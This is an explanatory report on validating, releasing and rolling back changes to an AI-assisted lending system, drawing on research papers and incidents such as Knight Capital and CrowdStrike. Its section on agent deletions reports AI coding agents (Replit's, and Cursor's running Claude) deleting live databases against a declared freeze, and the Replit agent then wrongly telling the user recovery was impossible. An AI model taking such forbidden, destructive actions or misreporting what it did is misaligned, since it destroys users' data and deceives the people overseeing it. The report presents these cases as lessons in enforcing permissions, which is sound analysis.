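| An authorised person or team signed the result | The signature on q matches a key in Sₚ(k) | The validation team signed it |
| The rules for the test are the same | q's contract digest equals the digest of k's contract in P | The same dependencies, maximum age and signers |
| The system will do the same job in the same setting | q's context digest equals the digest of χₐ | Still consumer loans |
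| Everything on the test's list of dependencies is the same | q lists Dₚ(k), and its digest for each item d in Dₚ(k) equals vₐ(d) | The same weights, threshold and test data |
| The result is recent enough | t ≤ q's run time + τₚ(k) | With a 90-day limit, valid until 30 August |
| The system passed | q's status is "pass" | It passed |

The lender has to run the test again if it raises the threshold to 0.75, because the threshold is on the list. Rewording the system prompt for the letter-reading model leaves the result valid, because the prompt isn't on the list. But the prompt affects which applications go to a person, and that may affect who gets a loan. If it does, the list is incomplete, and a result can meet all six conditions even though the system it describes is no longer in use.

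Mukhopadhyay and Nalla write D*(k) for the smallest set of things that can change the test's outcome. Reuse is safe only if the list Dₚ(k) includes everything in that set, or D*(k) ⊆ Dₚ(k). They prove that when this holds, reusing valid results leads to the same release decision as rerunning everything, as long as each listed item has a version and the test gives the same outcome from the same inputs.

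They also built a release gate, a program that lets a version into service only if every required test has a valid result. They tried nine manipulations and faults on it, and it blocked eight. The eight included a failed privacy test that someone had edited to read "pass", a robustness test signed by the model's own developers, and a high-risk system submitted as a low-risk one. A gate that checked signatures and the policy version, but not who had signed or which versions they had tested, blocked three of the nine. A gate that released whenever all the scheduled tests had passed blocked one.

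The ninth fault, a change to how a fairness test defined its groups, passed every gate because the definition wasn't on the test's list. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the score is evidence that the gate's logic works, but not that the gate would withstand a determined attacker.

### A replay of 714 pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes from 714 public projects to find out how often real dependency lists are incomplete. The projects use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is a series of stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. Developers list what each stage depends on, and DVC reruns a stage only when its own definition or something on its list changes. The researchers compared these lists with dependencies they traced automatically from the code files each stage loads and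 the settings files it names.

| Rule for rerunning stages | Runs avoided | Changes that relied on an outdated result | The same, counting changes to software libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the developers' lists | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add traced code files | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add traced code files and software libraries | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything if a changed file is on no list | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

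When the pipelines used the developers' lists, 218 of them (31%) relied on an outdated result at least once. Adding the traced code files removed most of these errors and required very little extra work. The results in the last column are less reassuring because tracing code doesn't account for updated software libraries. Nobody can tell from the files alone which library updates would have changed a result, so a lender making high-stakes decisions should probably put its libraries on every list and accept the extra runs.

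The researchers checked 40 of the flagged changes by hand. They confirmed that 36 involved a real dependency that the developers had not listed. The other four were errors by the researchers' tracing program. In 14 of the 36, the change had plausibly altered the stage's output, for instance by rewriting a system prompt. The other 22 were harmless, such as a new constant that nothing used yet. Together, the audit and the replay suggest that about 1.2% of all changes relied on a result that was probably wrong.

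The researchers were mostly unable to confirm this by running the code. Of the 40 flagged changes they sampled, only three ran to completion with consistent results, and one of those gave a different output after the change. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code.

Outdated results were most common in evaluation stages, which produce the test results that a release decision depends on. With the developers' lists, 4.9% of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused were outdated, compared with 2.0% for data preparation. One example is from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which estimates home values and publishes its pipeline. In January 2024 its staff corrected a line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. The line had capped estimated values at 1 instead of making 1 the minimum. The script wasn't on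 its own stage's list, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures.

The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before August 2024, when the office added its scripts to the lists, and in none of the 141 changes afterwards. The office may never have relied on an outdated figure, since its staff could have rerun the stage by hand.

A bank's error rate could be higher or lower, because many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments and a saved change is not a release. The tracing also misses some dependencies, such as files whose names the program works out while running.

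### Spot checks on reused results

A lender can look for gaps in its lists by rerunning a random sample of the tests whose results it would otherwise reuse. If it reruns a share ρ of them at each release, a gap that affects n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With ρ at 10% and n at 20, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Rerunning 20% would reduce it to about 1%.

The formula assumes that a rerun always reveals the gap, but if the change was harmless, the rerun gives the same result as before. Suppose a rerun gives a different result only 35% of the time, the share of audited changes that plausibly altered an output. The chance of catching the gap at each release then falls from 10% to 3.5%, and the chance of missing it across 20 releases is 0.965²⁰, or about 49%.

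If a spot check finds a gap, the lender has reason to distrust the whole list. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla simulated 10% spot checks on the histories of the 714 pipelines, assuming that every rerun exposed the gap. Adding each missing item to its list when it was found prevented only 22% of the changes that relied on outdated results, because developers kept creating new files and forgetting to list them. Switching the whole project to automatic tracing after the first discovery prevented 55%, and tracing from the start prevented 87%.

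### A register of test results

The lender also needs somewhere to keep these lists. In R-BED, the November 2026 method that ties each test result to the parts it depends on, Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register that also records when a result stops counting. An entry for the letter-reading model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model misses fewer than 1% of conflicts between letter and payroll |
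| Result | No misses in 300 letters that contain a conflict |
| Versions tested | Provider's dated release, system prompt 12, workflow 3 |
| Conditions tested | Typed letters in English |
| Date and owner | 15 June, head of validation |
| Review by | 15 September |
| Expires | 15 December |
| Events that void it | A major new model release, or a missed conflict in live use |
| What to do then | Rerun the letter test |
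| Permission that relies on it | Automatic approval of loans up to $20,000 |

When a part changes, the effect on the entry depends on how much the result relies on that part and how large the change is. Srivastava suggests these defaults:

| Size of the change | If the result depends critically on the part | If the part is relevant to the result | If the part is only peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
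| Patch (a very small change) | Someone reviews the result | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | The lender reruns the test | Someone reviews the result | Nothing happens |
| Major | The result becomes invalid | The lender reruns the test | Someone reviews the result |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. After a change that calls for a retest, the lender may rely on the old result until a stated deadline, but can't use that result to justify raising the $20,000 limit. A permission may not last longer than the evidence behind it. If the result becomes invalid, the claim goes back to "unresolved", and whoever granted the permission has to reconsider it.

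Someone still has to judge the size of each change, since a one-word prompt edit can look like a patch even when it alters lending policy.

Like the rest of the method, the register is untested in practice. Srivastava applied it only in a short demonstration script, to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. His published software package doesn't include the register, and he doesn't know how much work it would take to maintain at scale. Another reason for caution is that the register relies on the same kind of lists as those in the DVC study, which were missing at least one code file for 54% of the Python stages in the study.

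### 150 errors corrected and 120 new ones

When an old result no longer counts, the lender has to test again, and it usually wants to compare the new version with the old one. Suppose the provider offers a new release of the letter-reading model. The lender runs both releases on 10,000 old letters that its staff have labelled with the right answer:

| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
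| Old release right | 8,880 | 120 |
| Old release wrong | 150 | 850 |

On 10,000 test cases, the new release corrects 150 errors and makes 120 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.3%.

Because both releases read the same letters, the lender can use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the test ignores every case on which the two methods agree. That leaves 270 letters here. If the releases were equally good, each of the 270 would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, like a coin toss. The usual test statistic, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is the squared difference divided by the total:

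(150 − 120)² / (150 + 120) = 900/270 ≈ 3.33

This split gives a p-value of about 0.07, meaning that two equally good releases would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. That is above the customary 5% limit, but the releases may still differ, because 10,000 letters are too few to reliably detect a difference this small. By the formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the lender would need about 23,500 letters to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.3 points.

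Public rankings of models have the same weakness. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small for the test to resolve reliably, even with 12,032 questions. Results close to the 5% significance threshold can also depend on the method of calculation. For a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, one version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054.

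The 120 new errors would matter even if the gain were beyond doubt. Each is a letter that the lender used to read correctly, and the applicant gets no benefit from a correction to somebody else's letter. The errors may also be concentrated in one group:

| Letters from | Errors corrected | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers of permanent staff | 130 | 40 | 90 fewer errors |
| Employers of seasonal workers | 20 | 80 | 60 more errors |

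For seasonal workers, the test statistic is 60²/100 = 36, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The release would improve the lender's average but misread more letters from people whose income is already hard to document. Staff should read all 120 letters before the release, which would take perhaps a day or two.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls a case a "negative flip" if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. The paper divides the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right, since only those can get worse. For the lender, this rate is 120/9,000, or 1.3%.

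Real updates can involve far more change than this example. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small open models the same 2,000 questions ten times each and counted the questions on which performance changed by more than random variation would explain. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It got worse in physics and better in law, psychology and economics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with 15.3% of questions better and 12.7% worse, and it got worse in law. The evidence for the Qwen losses is weaker, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce just as many.

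Asking each question only once is an unreliable way to identify which cases changed. For the Llama pair, a single run at temperature zero flagged 329 questions as changed, but Cacioli's comparison of repeated runs found no reliable change in 83 of them. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough for a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The lender should therefore run the disputed letters several times on both releases before deciding that any of them is a new error.

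Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips on new cases, where nobody knows the right answer yet. They tested several families of open models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and on code. No signal was best for every update. A lender that found a good signal could send risky letters back to the old release, but it would have to keep both releases running. Many of the signals also require access to the model's internals, which a hosted service doesn't provide.

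### What 300 cases without a failure can show

The register entry above relies on a test in which the model caught the conflict in all 300 letters. This rules out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, because a model that misses 1% of conflicts would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that misses 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time. If 5,000 letters a year contain a conflict, a model that passed could still miss about 50 of them.

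One miss in 300 letters raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The lender should set the acceptable rate before the test, as Srivastava requires, because afterwards it will be tempting to decide that 1.6% is good enough.

The test is also much less informative about small groups than about applicants as a whole. If only 15 of the 300 letters came from employers of seasonal workers, finding no failures among those 15 is consistent with a failure rate as high as 18% for such letters.

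The letters also have to be independent. If ten large employers supplied all 300 letters, each from its own template, the lender has tested something closer to ten letters than 300. Kotawala found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro, where the number of unresolved gaps between neighbours rose from four to six after allowing for correlation between questions in the same subject.

### Ten updates that are each "not much worse"

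Because tests have limited precision, a lender may accept evidence that a new version isn't much worse than the old one. This is reasonable for a single update, especially if the new version is cheaper or more secure. But small permitted losses add up, as they do under the nuclear rule. If each of ten updates may lose one percentage point, accuracy can fall from 92% to 82% even though every update passes its test.

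Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that sorts patients into two groups. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Each update slightly worsened one measure and improved the other by half as much, and the next update reversed the two. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on one measure if the other improved.

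When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, it approved about ten versions on average, including the original, and both measures fell from 0.79 to about 0.72. When the rule required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, it approved only about one update, and both measures stayed at about 0.78.

Comparing each version only with the original, a safeguard discussed in the previous section, worked almost as well in that simulation but badly in another, where the original was weak. The first updates improved the system, and later ones alternately improved and worsened it. Because nearly every version beat the original, the rule accepted updates that lost much of the early gain. Both measures finished at 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the stricter rule. The lender should therefore compare each new version with the best one it has released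 as well as with the committee's approved baseline.

The stricter rule takes longer to approve good updates. In a simulation where every update was a large improvement, this delay lowered average sensitivity over the whole period to about 0.75, compared with 0.77 under the looser rule.

Controls on approving updates can also fail when the population changes. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), they limit errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. Feng and colleagues had tested a case where the ranking of two versions kept changing over time. The stricter rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for never updating. A lender could face a similar problem in a recession.

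### Reusing the same test cases

Labelling 10,000 letters is expensive, so the lender will want to use them again for the next update. But developers learn from each result, and if they adjust the prompt until the 120 new errors disappear, the system may improve on those letters without improving on next month's.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four FDA researchers, looked for ways to reuse test data safely. In their setup, developers learn only whether each update passed or failed. Even this leaks some information, because what a developer proposes next depends on the result. Over T updates, a developer could propose any of 2ᵀ − 1 versions, or 1,023 for ten updates. The simplest safe correction divides the usual 5% significance level by that number, so each of the ten updates would need a p-value below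 about 0.00005, a threshold few real improvements could meet.

Their methods are less severe. When an update passes, its share of the 5% goes to later tests, and the calculation accounts for how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, the methods still controlled bad approvals and let through substantially more good updates than earlier corrections. The simplest precaution for the lender is to keep the labelled letters away from the people who write the prompt and tell them only the outcome. The lender should then give them a separate set of letters to learn from.

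### A limit on risk for every future update

Fresh test cases for each update prevent overfitting, but the risk of approving a bad version still accumulates. If every proposed version is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to limit this risk over an unlimited number of updates.

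They consider AI agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion, such as whether a company should launch a new product feature. They want each agent to answer "yes" wrongly no more than 5% of the time. Every proposed version goes through the same steps:

1. Freeze the new version, including its model, prompts, tools and memory.
2. Simulate fresh data for a range of scenarios in which the right answer is "no".
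3. Run the new version on the data, alongside a standard analysis that never changes, and count the wrong answers.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
5. Release the version only if the limit is 4.52% or less in every scenario.

The method allows a total risk of 0.5% of ever approving a version whose true error rate is above 4.52%. This is why the limit is slightly below 5%: even after allowing for that risk, the error rate for any decision stays within 5%. The authors reserve 0.1% for uncertainty about the standard analysis and share the other 0.4% among the updates. Update number r gets:

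δᵣ = 6 × 0.004 / (π²r²)

The first update's share is about 0.24%, the second's 0.06% and the tenth's 0.0024%. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the shares total no more than 0.4%, however many updates there are. A rejected update uses up its share too, so nobody can keep resubmitting until something passes.

Sun and colleagues tested this on an agent that judges whether two medicines deliver the same amount of drug to the body and one that decides whether to launch product features. In each of 20 runs per agent, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive updates. With no checks, the worst error rates reached 9.8% for the medicine agent and 18.3% for the product agent. With the new method, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively.

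The agents also kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had if someone who knew each version's true error rate had picked the best valid updates. In one run, the developer model proposed checking the product data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the method rejected this, the model wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and that version passed.

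Reusing a fixed set of simulated tests for every update let through versions above 5% in a fifth of the runs for the medicine agent. For the product agent, it let none through and kept 98% of the ability to detect effects, slightly more than the new method. It worked there because the tests happened to cover the situations in which the bad updates failed.

The guarantee holds only if the simulated data follow the same distribution as real data and the agent cannot tell them apart. It also covers only the simulated scenarios. In tests on 690 other scenarios, the medicine agent's estimated error rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 and reached 5.8% in the worst. The agent must also run only once on each real case, because rerunning an unpredictable agent until it answers "yes" would invalidate the error limit.

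The method also needs a lot of data. By its formula, a version whose true error rate is one point below the limit may need about 24,000 simulated studies per scenario to be likely to pass if it is the first update, and about 41,000 if it is the tenth. A computer can generate these easily, and comparing the version with the standard analysis can reduce the number needed, but no lender could label tens of thousands of letters by hand for every release.

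Simulated employment letters would probably be tidier than real ones, so the lender may prefer to borrow only the idea of giving each new release a smaller share of the allowed risk. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of ever approving a release that misses more than 1% of conflicts. If it tests each release on 299 fresh letters and approves only those with no misses, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten bad releases in a row would pass. To keep the total chance at 5%, it would need 348 letters with no misses for the first release, rising to 806 for the tenth.

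## Releasing changes, undoing them and deciding how long to freeze

A new version that passes every test on past cases can still fail when it goes live. The payroll feed may respond more slowly at noon than it did in the test, or this month's applicants may differ from those in the archive. Engineers therefore release a change in stages, so that a fault affects only a few people before someone notices it.

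### From silent running to full release

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a month, or about 100 per working day, and wants to release version 4.2 of its scoring model. A staged release goes in this order:

1. Shadow running. Version 4.2 gets a copy of every live application and the lender stores its answers, but version 4.1 still makes the decisions.
2. Canary release. Version 4.2 decides a small share of real cases, such as 5%. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.
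3. Waiting. Staff watch measures that they chose before the release.
4. Widening or withdrawal. If the measures stay within their limits, the share rises to 20%, then 50%, then everyone, with a wait at each step. If they don't, version 4.1 takes over again.

Shadow running must not have side effects. If the letter-reading model can query an employer, its shadow copy would query the same employer again, so the lender should supply saved tool responses to the copy instead. Shadow running also can't show whether applicants approved only by version 4.2 would repay a loan, because version 4.1 refuses them one.

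A canary release reveals a crash within minutes but a subtle fault much more slowly. Suppose version 4.2 wrongly refuses 2% of applicants. If the canary handles five cases a day, or 25 a week, there is a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) that a week's cases include no wrong refusals. The lender needs 149 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one, which takes six weeks at a 5% share but a day and a half in shadow running. The lender will find the fault only if somebody also notices that the refusal was wrong.

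The lender should pick canary cases at random and keep each case on one version until it closes. Two similar people may get different answers on the same morning because different versions decide their cases. The lender can reduce this unfairness by running version 4.1 in the background on the cases version 4.2 decides, and having a person check every application that 4.2 refuses but 4.1 would have approved.

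These are invented limits for the release:

| Measure | Normal level | Stop widening at | Withdraw at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed data lookups | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Approvals that become refusals under version 4.2 | 1%, from the tests | 3% | 6% |
| Automatic refusals that a reviewer reverses | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Percentages mean little at first, since one case in 25 is 4%. Staff can read every canary case until they have a few hundred, and apply the limits after that. They should also compare canary cases with other cases from the same days, because a burst of advertising would change both groups. Repayment, the most important measure, takes months to observe, so a release can pass every stage and still turn out to be a mistake.

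### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

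In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and they reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The programme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have.

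Knight installed the code in stages, but this could not expose the fault because no orders used the new flag until the programme opened. A canary release therefore needs to handle a small share of live cases as well as run on a small share of machines.

Comparing all eight servers with the approved version would have caught the error. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the losses. This comparison is the physical audit described earlier, and a program can do it in seconds by comparing hashes.

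Knight also missed a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

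The attempt to undo the change made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. A lender could repeat this mistake by returning to model 4.1 while the data feed keeps sending fields in the format that version 4.2 expects. It should restore the whole baseline, including the feed format, and rehearse doing so before the release.

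Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to SEC (2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### CrowdStrike's update to every machine at once

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, has low-level access to the operating system on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, a Falcon update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out frequent content updates, which define the suspicious behaviour Falcon looks for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) stresses that these updates are configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". They did not go out in stages, and customers could not hold them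 back.

The fault had been in the program since February. A new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and in the first few live updates, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the rules in the July update needed a real value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

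CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got past each check. All 12 automated test cases used the wildcard. The validation program checked the faulty rule as if 21 values would arrive, so it passed the rule. The stress test in March had used a different rule, and CrowdStrike did not repeat the test for the new one.

A test with a real value in every field would have found the fault before release. A canary release would have contained it, because the first machines would have crashed before the rest received the new content. CrowdStrike has since added both. New content now goes to a canary group and then to successively wider "rings", with a waiting period between them, and customers can choose when and where to accept it.

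CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

The company had used its lighter procedure for the kind of change that looked less dangerous. Prompts, thresholds and policy files are also configuration, so a lender that releases its models in stages but applies prompt edits to every case at once has the same gap in its release process.

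### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing version 4.2 doesn't undo the decisions it has already made. A wrongly refused applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the lender may have paid out a loan it should have refused. The wrong refusals also stay in the lender's data, and the lender may train its next model on them.

Staff can easily find the affected cases if every decision record includes a baseline identifier. They list the cases that the faulty version decided, rerun each one on the corrected baseline with its frozen evidence, and note which outcomes change. Suppose version 4.2 ran for ten days on 20% of cases, or 200 applications, and staff find 12 wrong outcomes. If the lender had released that version to everyone at once, it would have had about 60 to repair.

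If the version wrongly refused someone, the lender should write to her, offer a new decision based on current facts, and correct any report it made to a credit bureau. If the version wrongly approved a loan, the lender can cancel it before paying out the money. Cancelling it afterwards would usually punish the borrower for the lender's mistake.

If the new version asked for extra documents by mistake, some applicants will have abandoned the form before any decision. The replay misses them, so the lender also has to search its unfinished applications. It can't rely on complaints to find affected cases, as the Medicaid errors in people's favour showed. When staff can't tell which cases a fault affected, they can restore everyone in the group, as the federal government instructed in the Medicaid case.

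Sometimes the lender cannot safely restore the old version. A provider may have retired the previous release of a hosted model, or the old serving software may contain the security flaw that the update was meant to fix. The lender then has to stop the harm another way, normally by sending the cases to people.

### The emergency route and its review

A flaw that attackers are already using can't wait for next month's committee meeting. An emergency route lets a few named people act at once, within limits, and requires the usual scrutiny afterwards. For the lender it might work like this:

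- The operations manager on duty may stop automatic decisions alone, at any time.
- Restoring the last approved baseline or installing a repair takes two people, one to do the work and one to check every server.
- They write down the reason, the change and the time before they start.
- The repair goes to a small group of machines first, even if the wait is only 30 minutes.
- The permission lapses after three days unless the normal procedure has approved the change by then.

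A malfunctioning system should be stopped before anyone diagnoses the fault, because diagnosis takes time. Knight Capital's technology team looked for the fault while its router kept sending orders, and the SEC criticised the company for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The later review should cover the cause as well as the repair. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed that desk's system and added a line to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Reviewers also need to confirm that there was an emergency. Fujitsu's staff completed many of their change forms after making the changes, and without a review this becomes normal practice.

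Emergency repairs have become much more common in 2026 because AI tools find security flaws faster and more cheaply. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Rushed repairs can fail because they change core systems. According to Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026), banks and the National Security Agency reportedly linked outages in November to such repairs.

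In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime. An organisation that uses its emergency release route every week should therefore build a fast ordinary route for those repairs, with automatic tests and a short canary stage.

### What a freeze protects, and the backlog behind it

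Many organisations freeze changes when a failure would do the most harm or when few staff are available to repair one. Shops often freeze changes before Christmas. Suppose the lender makes no changes from 1 December to 25 January, because borrowing peaks and half the engineers are away. It goes eight weeks without improvements in return for a lower risk of breaking the system during that time.

Changes accumulate during a freeze. If the lender's staff normally finish five a week, 40 will be ready when the freeze ends. If each has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a normal weekly release of five has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while releasing all 40 together has a 55% chance. Releasing the 40 changes weekly would produce the same expected number of faults, but when they are released together the faults arrive at once and are harder to trace, partly because 40 changes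 can interact in 780 pairs, compared with 10 pairs for five changes.

The lender can avoid most of this by releasing the backlog in batches of the usual size, starting with changes that reduce risk. It should also retest each change, since test results from early December may be out of date. Staff cause a similar problem before the freeze if they rush unfinished work through in the last week of November.

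A freeze also covers only the parts the lender controls, so its suppliers can still change theirs while fewer people are watching.

Slowing changes down is a milder alternative. Fortune (2026) counted four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, engineers working on 335 critical systems had to get two reviews and document each change before installing it.

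AI's role in those failures is disputed. According to a Financial Times account summarised by Fortune, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but the phrase was later deleted. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Two reviewers might have questioned the advice, whatever its source.

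### The Replit agent and the freeze it could break

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes programs from plain-language descriptions. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

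SaaStr recounts that Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters. But Replit used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had permission to alter it. When some of its queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). When he asked the agent for an explanation, it answered that it had panicked. This answer is weak evidence of the real cause, as are a model's stated reasons for refusing a loan.

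The freeze declared at SaaStr was only an instruction to the agent. An instruction makes some of a language model's outputs less likely, but the software that carries out the model's commands doesn't check them against that instruction. By contrast, a database checks each command against the sender's permissions and rejects a forbidden one, whatever led the agent to send it.

Replit separated the development database from the production one, and its documentation now states that the agent "is not able to modify the production database". The agent can still read production data through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production one. It marks changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a hurried user could still approve a deletion. Replit was also adding a planning mode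 so that users could talk to the agent without altering anything, but SaaStr points out that this mode wouldn't enforce a freeze by itself.

Under an enforced freeze, the lender's release software blocks every installation until the end date, and agents have read-only access to live systems. In an emergency, two people acting together can override the freeze with a credential that expires after a few hours. Backups should be kept in a separate account that none of these credentials can access.

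### Similar deletions in 2026

On 25 April 2026 Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, a software company serving car rental firms, described a similar deletion. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, erased the company's live database while working on a test system. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

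A company called Railway hosted the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway delayed deletions made on its website for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but deletions sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

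Crane also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his complaint that one command could delete the data and its backups without any confirmation. Railway says it also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Crane and Railway have opposing interests, so their agreement that the token was too broad is fairly good evidence.

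In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for a test one. The agent again had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

The Financial Times linked a smaller failure at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 to Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed a badly configured role (a set of permissions) and argued that any tool or person could have caused the same problem. Even by Amazon's account, the remedy was tighter permissions. GeekWire reports both accounts.

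### How a fixed model drifts

The first argument against long freezes is drift, a change in the world or in the incoming data that makes a fixed model less accurate. Hospitals have studied drift for longer than most organizations because their prediction models run for years and the hospitals eventually learn what happened to each patient.

Drift can damage a model's discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk, so that those who fall ill tend to have higher scores than those who don't. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% fall ill.

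Suppose better surgery cuts every patient's odds of dying by 43%. A patient whose risk was 10% now has a risk of 6%, and one whose risk was 20% now has a risk of about 12.5%. A frozen model still predicts 10% and 20%. It ranks patients as well as before, so a hospital that monitors only this ranking ability, called discrimination, will see no problem. But if doctors withhold an operation when the predicted risk is above 15%, they will turn away the second patient because of an outdated prediction. The hospital can correct the predictions by recalibrating the model, which here means multiplying all the predicted odds by 0.57 without retraining.

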